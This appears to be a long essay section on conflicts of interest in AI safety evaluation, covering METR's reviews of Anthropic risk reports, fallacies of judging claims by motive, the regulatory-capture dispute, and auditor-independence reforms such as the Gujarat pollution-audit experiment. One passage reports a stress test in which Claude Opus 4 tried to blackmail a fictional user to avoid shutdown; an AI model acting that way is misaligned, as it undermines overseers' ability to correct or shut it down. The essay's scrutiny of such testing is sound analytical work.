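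METR has published more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports than of any other developer's, and their conclusions are mixed. In October 2025 it agreed with Anthropic's assessment that its models posed a low risk of sabotage. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and published an appendix on how its review had changed between them, so readers can check whether METR softened its language. Two months later, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

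Two more reviews followed in the autumn, both of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarised METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. In November METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

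Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined METR, went further and wrote that a threshold in Anthropic's policy for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her post and says METR's researchers had not expected so much acceleration. It is mildly reassuring that they reported a result that contradicted their forecasts, and that someone from the funding network at the centre of the dispute made one of the more awkward statements about Anthropic.

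Both autumn reviews criticise Anthropic's reasoning but accept its reassuring conclusion. An honest evaluator would write this if Anthropic's models were fairly safe and its arguments were sloppy. A captured evaluator might write the same thing, because criticising the methods makes the evaluator look independent and does the company little harm. METR also wrote both reviews after Bass's post, when it had an unusually strong reason to look tough on Anthropic.

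Anthropic's valuation grew about sixteenfold between February 2025 and May 2026, from $60 billion to $965 billion, and any donor's stake would have grown with it. That allows another crude test. If the larger stakes had influenced METR, its reviews should have become more favorable to Anthropic, but METR agreed with the company in October 2025 and rejected its argument in May 2026. However, those reviews covered different risks, and METR might have been even harsher in May without the donors.

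Bass's theory is also difficult to test because he thinks METR's network benefits both from Anthropic's success and from public alarm about AI. On that view, a reassuring report would protect the value of Anthropic shares, and a frightening one would bring in donations. Unless critics specify in advance which findings would count against their theory, METR can't clear itself with any report.

There are too few reports to test even a clear prediction. Cochrane needed thousands of trials to estimate that company sponsorship makes a favourable result about 1.27 times as likely. A bias of that size would be undetectable in half a dozen reviews of one developer. Developers also decide which projects METR can do and what it can publish, so the published reports aren't a fair sample of its judgements.

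A more convincing test would be to give a second evaluator the same confidential evidence and have it write its conclusions before seeing METR's. If the second evaluator were consistently harsher on Anthropic but agreed with METR about OpenAI, the suspicion that METR is lenient toward Anthropic would deserve much more weight. The UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise to do this, but METR lists the institute among its funders.

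## Can a declared interest show why someone criticises or endorses?

A declared interest tells readers what someone stands to gain or lose. People often use it to decide why the person said something, and even whether it is true. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would favour it. He had a real interest to point to, because Anthropic sells AI models and regulation affects its competitors too. But getting from that interest to the conclusion that Anthropic's warnings are false takes three inferences:

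1. From interest to motive: Anthropic could profit from its warnings, so that is why it makes them.
2. From motive to bias: it makes the warnings for profit, so profit distorts its judgement of the danger.
3. From bias to falsehood: profit distorts its judgement, so the danger isn't real.

### How each inference can fail

A week after Sacks made his accusation, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic against him (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). According to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*, Hoffman disclosed that Greylock, the investment firm where he is a partner, had put money into Anthropic. He may have praised Anthropic because Greylock owned part of it. But investors usually back companies they already think well of, so his good opinion could also have come first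 and led to the investment. His disclosure is consistent with both explanations.

People sometimes explain an unwelcome opinion by guessing at an interest behind it. Michael Siegel, a tobacco control researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities when he began to criticise anti-smoking groups for exaggerating some of the effects of second-hand smoke. Siegel writes in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that people then accused him of taking money from tobacco companies, and that he was expelled from a tobacco policy mailing list.

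Even a known motive doesn't establish bias. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut it down. The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, said he wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how the researchers kept closing off the model's harmless options until blackmail was the best way left to achieve its goal. Whether this distorted their conclusions depends on what they concluded. The test is decent evidence that the model can resort to blackmail, but very poor evidence of how often it would do so in normal use. Another of the researchers, Evan Hubinger, said they had always presented it as a stress test.

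Sacks said that tests like this one used "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines", a claim about both methods and motives. He was citing a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had criticised the methods in much more detail. The institute said many such studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and exaggerated their results. Researchers could respond to these points one by one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, could point out that the institute had credited his paper with a strong control condition, but he couldn't have shown in the same way that he didn't want headlines.

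A claim can be true even when the person making it is obviously biased. Undark's *Policing Big Pharma’s Influence Over Doctors’ Treatment Guidelines* describes how Samir Grover, a gastroenterologist, saw another physician present identical data on a bowel disease drug twice. The first time, the speaker recommended the drug. A week later, at a lecture that a different manufacturer paid for, he called it ineffective. Anyone who attended both lectures could reasonably conclude that a sponsor had influenced at least one of them. They still wouldn't know whether the drug worked, since one of the lectures may well have been right.

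Institutions sometimes skip this last question. In 2007 Deborah Rice chaired a panel that reviewed the safety of deca-BDE, a flame retardant, for the US Environmental Protection Agency. The American Chemistry Council, which represents the chemical industry, accused Rice of bias, partly because she had told Maine's legislature that the chemical was dangerous and that the state should phase it out. The council did not contest the content of the panel's report. According to *The Case of Deborah Rice*, the agency dismissed her without examining the charge and deleted her comments from the report. Her testimony in Maine had no bearing on whether those comments were sound, and the agency could have explained any mistakes in them.

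### Ad hominem arguments and the genetic fallacy

An ad hominem argument attacks the speaker instead of the claim. In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), the philosopher Douglas Walton distinguished several versions. One attacks a person's character. Another, the circumstantial ad hominem, points to a clash between what people say and what they do, as when a child who is told not to smoke replies that the parent smokes. Walton treated the charge that someone has something to gain as a separate version, the argument from bias, though many textbooks call that circumstantial too.

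Walton didn't think these arguments were always fallacious. A child can reasonably wonder how serious the smoking parent is, but the medical evidence against smoking is the same whoever presents it. Likewise, someone with a stake in a conclusion may be less likely to have weighed the evidence fairly, which is a reason to give their conclusion less credit and ask more questions. The argument becomes a fallacy when a critic treats that stake as a refutation of the conclusion.

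The genetic fallacy is the closely related mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are poor evidence about molecules, but chemists accept the ring because experiments support it. Similarly, Anthropic's commercial interest could be the reason it started looking for a danger that turns out to be real.

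Who makes a claim matters when the main reason to believe it is that they made it. If Dario Amodei argues that regulation often restrains powerful companies, readers can weigh the argument without knowing who he is, just as they can rerun a benchmark whose code and data are public. But if Anthropic says that tests it can't publish found no serious danger, readers have to rely on its honesty and competence, and its financial stake bears directly on both. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

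How much a reader has to take on trust also depends on the reader's expertise. A specialist may be able to check a statistical argument that an official can only accept or reject. A writer for the Petrie-Flom Center's *Conflicts of Interest*, discussing new guidelines on cholesterol-lowering statins, admitted not knowing who was right on the merits and said that a layperson has to use proxies. An author's interests are a reasonable proxy for someone in that position, but they are a poor reason for a specialist to skip data they could have read.

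*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* divides personal attacks on scientists into allegations of misconduct, attacks on motives and attacks on competence. It notes that attacks on competence are rare in peer-reviewed articles, but that attacks on motives, often over conflicts of interest, have appeared in them. Scientists may consider it more polite to mention a colleague's funding than to question their ability, and a declared interest gives them something factual to mention.

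### How much an interested person's word is worth

A biased source can still provide information, and a calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much. Suppose an insider owns shares in a developer that has just built a new model. Before she says anything, a reader thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. She endorses it with probability 0.95 if it is safe and 0.6 if it is unsafe, and otherwise she criticises it.

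Now imagine 200 such models, 100 of them safe. She endorses 95 of the safe ones and 60 of the unsafe ones. Of her 155 endorsements, 95 are therefore correct, so an endorsement raises the chance that a model is safe from 50% to 61%:

P(safe, given endorsement) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

She criticises 40 unsafe models and only 5 safe ones. Since 40 of her 45 criticisms are correct, a criticism raises the chance that a model is unsafe to 89%. Readers learn much more from her criticism than from her praise because she so rarely criticises a safe model.

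This insider is badly biased, since she endorses most of the unsafe models. Yet 61% of her endorsements are correct, so a reader who assumed that any model she endorsed was unsafe would usually be wrong.

The result changes if warnings also benefit her, for example because they attract attention or encourage rules that hold back competitors. Suppose she still criticises an unsafe model with probability 0.4, but now criticises a safe one with probability 0.3. Out of 200 models, she criticises 70, and 40 of those criticisms are correct.

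| | Warnings only cost her | Warnings also benefit her |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she criticises an unsafe model | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that she criticises a safe model | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the model is unsafe after she criticises it | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Chance that the model is safe after she endorses it | 0.61 | 0.54 |

In the second case she tells the reader very little. The reader's conclusion also depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who initially gave the model a 10% chance of being unsafe should raise that to 47% after a criticism in the first case, but only to 13% in the second.

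Disclosure doesn't supply any of these probabilities. Suppose two insiders each declare $3 million in shares, and half of all models are safe. One insider endorses 95% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones, so a model she endorses is 95% likely to be safe. The other endorses every model, so a model she endorses is still only 50% likely to be safe. Because their declarations are identical, a reader would need a record of what each had said about earlier models whose safety later became clear. For the most serious AI risks, there is hardly any such record.

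### Statements against interest

American courts apply a version of this reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, or second-hand reports of what somebody said, but a federal rule allows certain statements that went strongly against the speaker's interests. The speaker must be unavailable to testify, and the statement must be one that a reasonable person would have made only if they believed it. A statement can meet that condition and still be false, because the speaker may have been sincerely mistaken.

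In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up shares he could have earned by staying. Anthropic's share price is therefore a poor explanation for his warning, because an employee who wanted to get rich would probably have kept quiet and waited for the flotation two months later.

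But Coxon lost those shares by resigning, and he would have lost them even if he hadn't issued a warning. The sacrifice is therefore good evidence that he wanted to leave and weaker evidence about why he issued the warning. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many shares he gave up and what he expected to gain elsewhere, such as a new job or a larger audience.

Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, casts doubt on the warning for a different reason. He writes that it looked spontaneous, but that a communications firm, DEY, was seeking interviews for Coxon. That suggests some planning, but it is much weaker evidence of insincerity, because someone who really expects a catastrophe would want help reaching the public, just as an opportunist would.

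Asked on television whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei said that Coxon hadn't primarily been expressing concerns about Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. Amodei's shares gave him an obvious interest in that interpretation, but Coxon's correction is a better reason to reject it.

None of this shows that Coxon is right about the danger. Colleagues with the same information stayed. Their unvested shares gave them a reason to, but some may simply have disagreed with him. A costly warning deserves a closer look at the reasons behind it, but it can't replace those reasons.

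### The regulatory capture charge

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators end up serving the companies they are meant to control. For more than a year, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking it. On a podcast in May 2025 he accepted that job losses and loss of control of AI were legitimate worries, but said that Amodei was exaggerating them beyond any evidence and that there was "an agenda here". That October he wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was comparing a proposed federal system for testing models before release to the department of motor vehicles, which Americans associate with long queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a very sympathetic account, collects these statements.

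As Fortune (2026) explains his theory, Anthropic uses fear to persuade the government to regulate, and expensive rules then keep out smaller competitors. This is possible, since a company with billions in revenue can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up can't, and Anthropic does lobby. It spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter, according to tportal, a Croatian news site relaying a report by Gizmodo. But OpenAI, Meta and Google spent more, so lobbying alone doesn't distinguish Anthropic from them.

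Amodei answered the October charge partly with details that anyone could check. Sacks had complained about Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires more openness from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Amodei pointed out that the law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

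The revenue threshold is a good reply to the claim that this law hurts start-ups. It doesn't answer the broader charge, because a law can help Anthropic against large rivals, and a later federal law might have no such threshold. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could want thousands of start-ups to buy Claude and still prefer that none of them built a competing model.

The argument became more general in August 2026. According to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (The Indian Express, 2026), Amodei objected to a "Silicon Valley shorthand" that equates regulation with regulatory capture, and said many people outside the industry see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Sacks replied that wealthy industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want. Each is right about some regulations, so neither remark helps much in judging a particular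 bill.

A company can also benefit from a rule that is good for everyone else. The economist Bruce Yandle (1983) described how American bans on Sunday alcohol sales were supported by Baptists, who objected to drinking, and by bootleggers, who made more money when the legal shops were closed. The bootleggers' profits are a reason to check who wrote the details of the law, but they aren't evidence of whether Sunday closing reduced drunkenness.

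Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and, as an investor in start-ups, could himself gain from light regulation. He said he and the firm had sold most of their AI and cryptocurrency holdings. But in July 2025 Vultron, an AI start-up that makes tools for government contractors, announced a $22 million investment with backing from Craft. The announcement mentioned that Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had co-founded the firm. Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote to ask him whether he had worked more than the 130 days the law allowed in his type of government post. tportal adds that many people considered his charge against Anthropic hypocritical.

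Sacks's accusation may be hypocritical, but that isn't evidence that he is wrong. Answering it by pointing to Craft's investments is a tu quoque, or "you too", argument. The three inferences are no safer when applied to Sacks than to Anthropic. He might oppose regulation because he invests in start-ups, or he might invest in them because he has long believed that small, lightly regulated companies produce the best technology. His investments are most relevant to what the public had to take on trust, such as his private advice to the president. Others can examine his prediction that pre-release testing would cause long delays, for instance by looking at how long existing tests take.

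### Amodei's list of costly decisions

In October 2026 Amodei made a more elaborate defence of Anthropic's motives, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill, among other things. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei listed nine decisions he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. For example, Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought this had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. He also cited biological safeguards so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control.

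Amodei acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his list. For example, holding back Mythos may have avoided a scandal, strict safeguards may reassure large customers, and refusing Chinese business may please the US government. But selfish explanations are easy to invent, and there is no penalty for being wrong. It is more useful to ask how likely each decision would have been if Anthropic cared only about profit. A purely profit-seeking company might well have delayed a dangerous model for two weeks, but a four-month delay is harder to explain that way, if Amodei is right about what it cost.

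But that cost is his own estimate, and a costly choice shows a motive only if the company could have chosen otherwise. The blogger Zvi (thezvi) accepts that the nine decisions were expensive and doesn't regard any of them as a nefarious scheme. But he thinks other legitimate considerations, including some the public couldn't see, left Anthropic no choice in several cases.

Amodei also chose what went on the list. Calvin's list had nine items too, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't assure safety, and the draft bill. Amodei described the first four of Calvin's items as ordinary business, defended two as necessary flexibility and agreed that the company could have handled the last three better. Readers can't infer the company's motives by comparing nine good decisions with nine bad ones,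 because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many decisions each man left out. For much the same reason, they can't tell from published safety papers how many safeguards fail.

### One stake, opposite statements

Critics have used the same commercial interest to explain why Anthropic wants strict rules and why it wants weak ones. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* asks who benefits from Amodei's call to slow down AI development, and answers that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic from newer companies and perhaps from open-source models. A leaked Anthropic draft bill combined somewhat stronger transparency rules with weaker enforcement than an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and would have overridden important state laws. Zvi concluded in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's policy team had put the company's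 business interests ahead of safety.

In one column, Wilcox attributes Anthropic's frightening warnings to its wish to rig the rules in its favour, and mentions its looser safety commitments as a step towards a "trillion-dollar payday". If Anthropic had instead stopped warning people and tightened its commitments, he could still have blamed self-interest, by saying that it was hiding the danger to protect sales and that the tighter commitments were a publicity stunt.

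An explanation that fits every possible statement equally well gets no support from any of them. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that profit determines Anthropic's policy, and that the company is as likely to propose a strict bill as a weak one whether or not it does. The critic should then still put the chance at 50% after seeing either bill. The critic may be right about profit, but that opinion must rest on something other than the bill.

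The two criticisms are compatible if Anthropic wants rules that are strict for its competitors and lenient for itself. In that case, the bill's burdens should fall mainly on other companies and its exemptions should mainly benefit Anthropic, which anyone with a copy can check. Charlie Bullock, whose comments Zvi quotes, did roughly this. He found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act on a regulator's power to make new rules and to order an emergency shutdown, but better in some respects, including auditors' access to information.

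Bullock also offered an explanation unconnected to profit. A company that took safety seriously but didn't trust the president might want to limit exactly those two powers, since they would be the easiest to abuse against a developer the president disliked. Anthropic would benefit from the limits under either explanation, so the bill's text can't settle which is right. Lawmakers can still use the text to decide what to change without knowing Anthropic's motives.

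Amodei has questioned other people's motives too. In November 2026, a week after Anthropic's flotation, he accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for promoting human control over AI, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which carries an Axios report. He added that they did nothing different in their products. The second remark is more useful because rivals could disprove it by pointing to a feature that gives users more control.

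### The medical argument over unfair suspicion

Doctors have argued for decades about whether conflict-of-interest rules treat people as guilty without evidence. In 1993 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman called the concern with conflicts of interest "the new McCarthyism in science", after the 1950s campaign that ruined American careers over suspected communist ties. He thought labelling authors by their funding encouraged readers to dismiss a paper because of who wrote it.

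A speaker for *The Lancet* took up Rothman's phrase in *Academic Debate* and described how the journal once refused to use statistical reviewers who worked in the drug industry. After one statistician asked whether his job really made his scientific opinion worthless, the journal decided its policy had been wrong. This case is fairly easy because an editor can check a statistician's reasoning or ask another statistician to check it.

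Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist and correspondent for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, revived Rothman's complaint in three articles in 2015. She accepted that industry money can cause bias, but thought outrage at drug companies had produced a bias of its own. In an interview with IRB Advisor, a newsletter about research ethics boards, she cited a survey in which members of these boards reported bias against industry more often than bias in its favour. She suspected that panels which exclude everyone with industry ties may select people who dislike industry. She had wanted to do industry work herself, but turned it down because she feared losing her credibility as a writer.

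She also argued that nobody can separate the motives involved. Doctors may want money, tenure, a political result or to treat patients well, and researchers can't randomly assign doctors a motive and compare the results (Rosenbaum 2015, *Understanding Bias*).

Three former senior editors of the same journal, Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell, replied in *The BMJ* with *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* (2015), which called her series "a seriously flawed and inflammatory attack" on conflict-of-interest policies. Their main point, borrowed from Thompson, was that these policies are not accusations. Judges step aside from cases in which they have a financial interest, and journalists are expected to avoid such stories, because outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the interest had affected them. In *Are conflicts of interest in medicine so bad?* (2015), *The BMJ* gave the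 same reason for banning authors with industry ties from its educational articles, and said it did not believe that everyone who takes industry money is biased.

Rosenbaum's point about motives supports her opponents here. If nobody can tell which doctors money has influenced, a journal can't publish only the uninfluenced ones, so a general rule looks more sensible. Such a rule also avoids all three inferences, because the editor doesn't have to judge a particular author's motives, bias or accuracy.

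The 2013 statin guidelines illustrate the disagreement. Rosenbaum told IRB Advisor that critics had maligned them over conflicts that "didn't really exist", and that patients might refuse useful drugs as a result. But according to the Petrie-Flom Center, six of the 15 panel members, including a co-chair, had disclosed recent or current ties to makers of cholesterol drugs. On the standard definition, those ties were conflicts whether or not they influenced anyone. If Rosenbaum meant that the money hadn't affected the panel's advice, she may have been right, but she couldn't know its members' motives any better than the critics could. Her worry about patients is still serious, because an unfounded accusation of bias can do harm even if the recommendation stands.

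Steinbrook and colleagues are less convincing on the drawbacks of strict rules. Rosenbaum feared that people without conflicts would replace the real experts on panels and in writing reviews. Steinbrook and colleagues dismissed this as a straw man, but they also defended the *New England Journal*'s old ban on editorials and reviews by people with conflicts, so they did want some replacement. Kassirer and Angell recalled that, when they ran the journal, it was "nearly always possible" to find outstanding authors without a conflict. But nearly half of the journal's drug reviews broke the ban during a period that overlaps with their time in charge.

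Their case for the ban is strongest where they limit the ban to articles that rest on the author's judgement rather than on new data. The same distinction separates a fair question about bias from a genetic fallacy, and it explains why *The Lancet* could safely reverse its position on industry statisticians while *The BMJ* kept authors with conflicts of interest out of its educational articles.

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. An article in The New Republic quotes *The BMJ*'s editors conceding that criticism of the drug industry "is often reflexive and unfair". Its writer thought Rosenbaum was right that bias is everywhere but had understated the evidence that company-funded trials favour the company's drug. He proposed putting the data from published trials online so that anyone could redo the analysis. Readers would then have less reason to care about the authors'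 motives, though they would still have to worry about unpublished trials.

Vikas Saini, who runs a health policy institute, told CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that conflict-of-interest rules should depend on the stage of the work. He saw little wrong with doctors and companies developing an idea together, or even running a pilot study. He was much more worried when a company helped to design the decisive trial of a drug that could earn it hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI safety researcher could similarly work with a developer on a new testing method, then let someone else decide whether the developer's next model passes.

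## Which rules go beyond disclosure, and do AI laws use them?

Letting someone else decide whether a model passes only helps if that person doesn't depend on the developer. Other industries have tried several ways to make auditors less dependent, and each removes a particular reason to please the client:

- **A ban on other business** stops a company from rewarding a lenient auditor with consulting work.
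- **Rotation** makes the company change auditors after a fixed number of years. The auditor has less future income to protect, and knows that a successor may find its mistakes.
- **A cooling-off period** makes people wait before moving between the auditor and the company, so an audit is less useful as a job interview.
- **Appointment by a third party** stops the company from picking a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one.
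- **Pooled payment** puts money from many companies into one fund, so no single company can cut an auditor's income.
- **Re-checking a sample of audits** makes it more likely that someone will catch a false report.

Financial auditing uses several of these tools, but in most countries companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

### Financial auditors after Enron

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt the next year, after it admitted that its accounts had overstated its profits and understated its debts. An Andersen partner who challenged the accounts risked losing both kinds of income, though the fees don't prove that Andersen was lenient with Enron. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

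The Act bars auditors from selling bookkeeping, valuations and several other services to the listed companies they audit. The partner in charge must hand over to a colleague after five years. If a company hires someone from its audit team as chief executive or head of finance, the audit firm generally can't audit that company for a year. A committee of directors independent of management appoints the auditor and sets its pay.

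The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from the work. Its money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so US law already uses pooled payment for inspecting audits, though not for the audits themselves. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The inspectors look for risky audits, so the general rate is probably lower, and poor evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Disclosing the auditors' fees would not have revealed these failures.

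Congress stopped short of requiring companies to change audit firms. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, had testified in favour of such a requirement. Changing only the partner is a much weaker rule, because the firm still wants to keep the client.

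Some rules go beyond disclosure and limit a company's choice of auditor. The EU generally makes large listed companies change audit firms after ten years, or later if they put the work out to tender. In South Korea, many listed companies choose their own auditor for six years and then must use the regulator's choice for the next three.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the company issuing the bond usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into bonds could show a proposed deal to several agencies and hire the most generous. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

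Much of that could have been an honest mistake, since many people who didn't sell ratings also thought house prices would keep rising. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that are more informative about the conflict of interest. One found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

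Reformers mostly left the basic arrangement in place. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the main credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that an agency would earn something even if the bank then hired a competitor. An agency now lost less by giving a harsh opinion, but banks could still take their business elsewhere. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system in which a board would assign agencies to rate some of the banks' deals. The SEC published its study in 2012 and never adopted the system.

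Having investors pay for ratings instead also causes problems. Investors who already own a bond may not want it downgraded, and others can benefit from a rating without paying for it. Changing who pays therefore replaces one secondary interest with another, which may be weaker but still needs checking.

Credit rating agencies also show that reputation is not enough to keep evaluators strict. Three agencies dominated the market, and each had a reputation built over decades to lose. AI evaluation also has only a few well-known organisations, and reputation may not keep them strict once large fees are involved.

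### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on third-party appointment and pooled payment comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, with readings of pollutants in their waste water and chimney smoke. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The system already barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

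These safeguards didn't work well. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory. Many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They assigned about half of the plants to the new system at random and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

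1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant had to accept the one it got.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

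Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered surprise re-checks at some plants under the old system, which let them compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. The percentages below follow from their estimates for all eight pollutants.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks |
|---|---|---|
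| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

Auditors overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points under the old system. The new system cut the overstatement by about 80%, to roughly 5 points.

Under the old system, auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. For dust and soot from boilers, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. If plants had been aiming to pollute as much as the law allowed, the re-checks would have shown the same cluster. Auditors most likely invented figures that would pass without attracting attention. They didn't entirely stop under the new system, where 39% of their readings fell in this range, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

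The improvement seems to come from firms responding to different incentives, rather than from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants they could reach. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings normally vary). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the true effect could be very small. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate depended heavily on a few extremely dirty plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11, which chance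 could plausibly explain.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Plants slightly over the limit didn't clean up, probably because they had little to fear from the regulator. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in less than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% of cases where they found it above ten times the limit. Better audits seem to have reduced pollution only where somebody was likely to act on them.

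Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, even though real pollution was probably falling. The bonus therefore seems to have helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that some parts would do little alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks could simply keep the money, or share it with the plant.

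They estimate the costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the people re-checking the audits might eventually have started to collude with the auditors.

### How much of this applies to AI?

In the result I find most relevant, many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they already had to rotate and could lose their licences. Such rules clearly aren't enough when the client chooses and pays the auditor and nobody checks the work. This doesn't mean AI evaluators are equally dishonest, since a nonprofit that publishes long reports under its researchers' names is very different from a firm selling cheap certificates to textile factories.

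Random assignment would be harder with AI because there are so few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three organisations could competently audit a frontier developer, and one were lenient, a developer would still get the lenient one a third of the time. But the developer couldn't drop a strict auditor after a bad report, which may be the most valuable part of the reform.

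Assigning auditors by lottery would also waste a lot of effort if the auditor changed every year, because an AI auditor has to learn how a company trains, tests and monitors its models before it can judge them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments, perhaps of several years, in industries with this problem.

A lottery also wouldn't stop a developer from withdrawing other support, such as the free tokens METR receives. A rule could require developers to offer every qualified evaluator the same terms, whatever the evaluator had written about them.

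Re-checking works best when there is a correct answer. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers. A second evaluator could also repeat a test on a saved copy of an AI model. That would be easier in one way, because a saved model doesn't change from week to week as a factory's emissions do. But auditors also have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and two honest experts could easily disagree about that. They could also disagree about test results, as METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

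A bonus for agreeing with the re-check would therefore be a bad idea for most AI audits. It would reward auditors for guessing what the second team would conclude, and could discourage unusual but correct objections. A better re-check would cover the facts behind a conclusion, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it described and whether the developer showed the auditor the relevant records.

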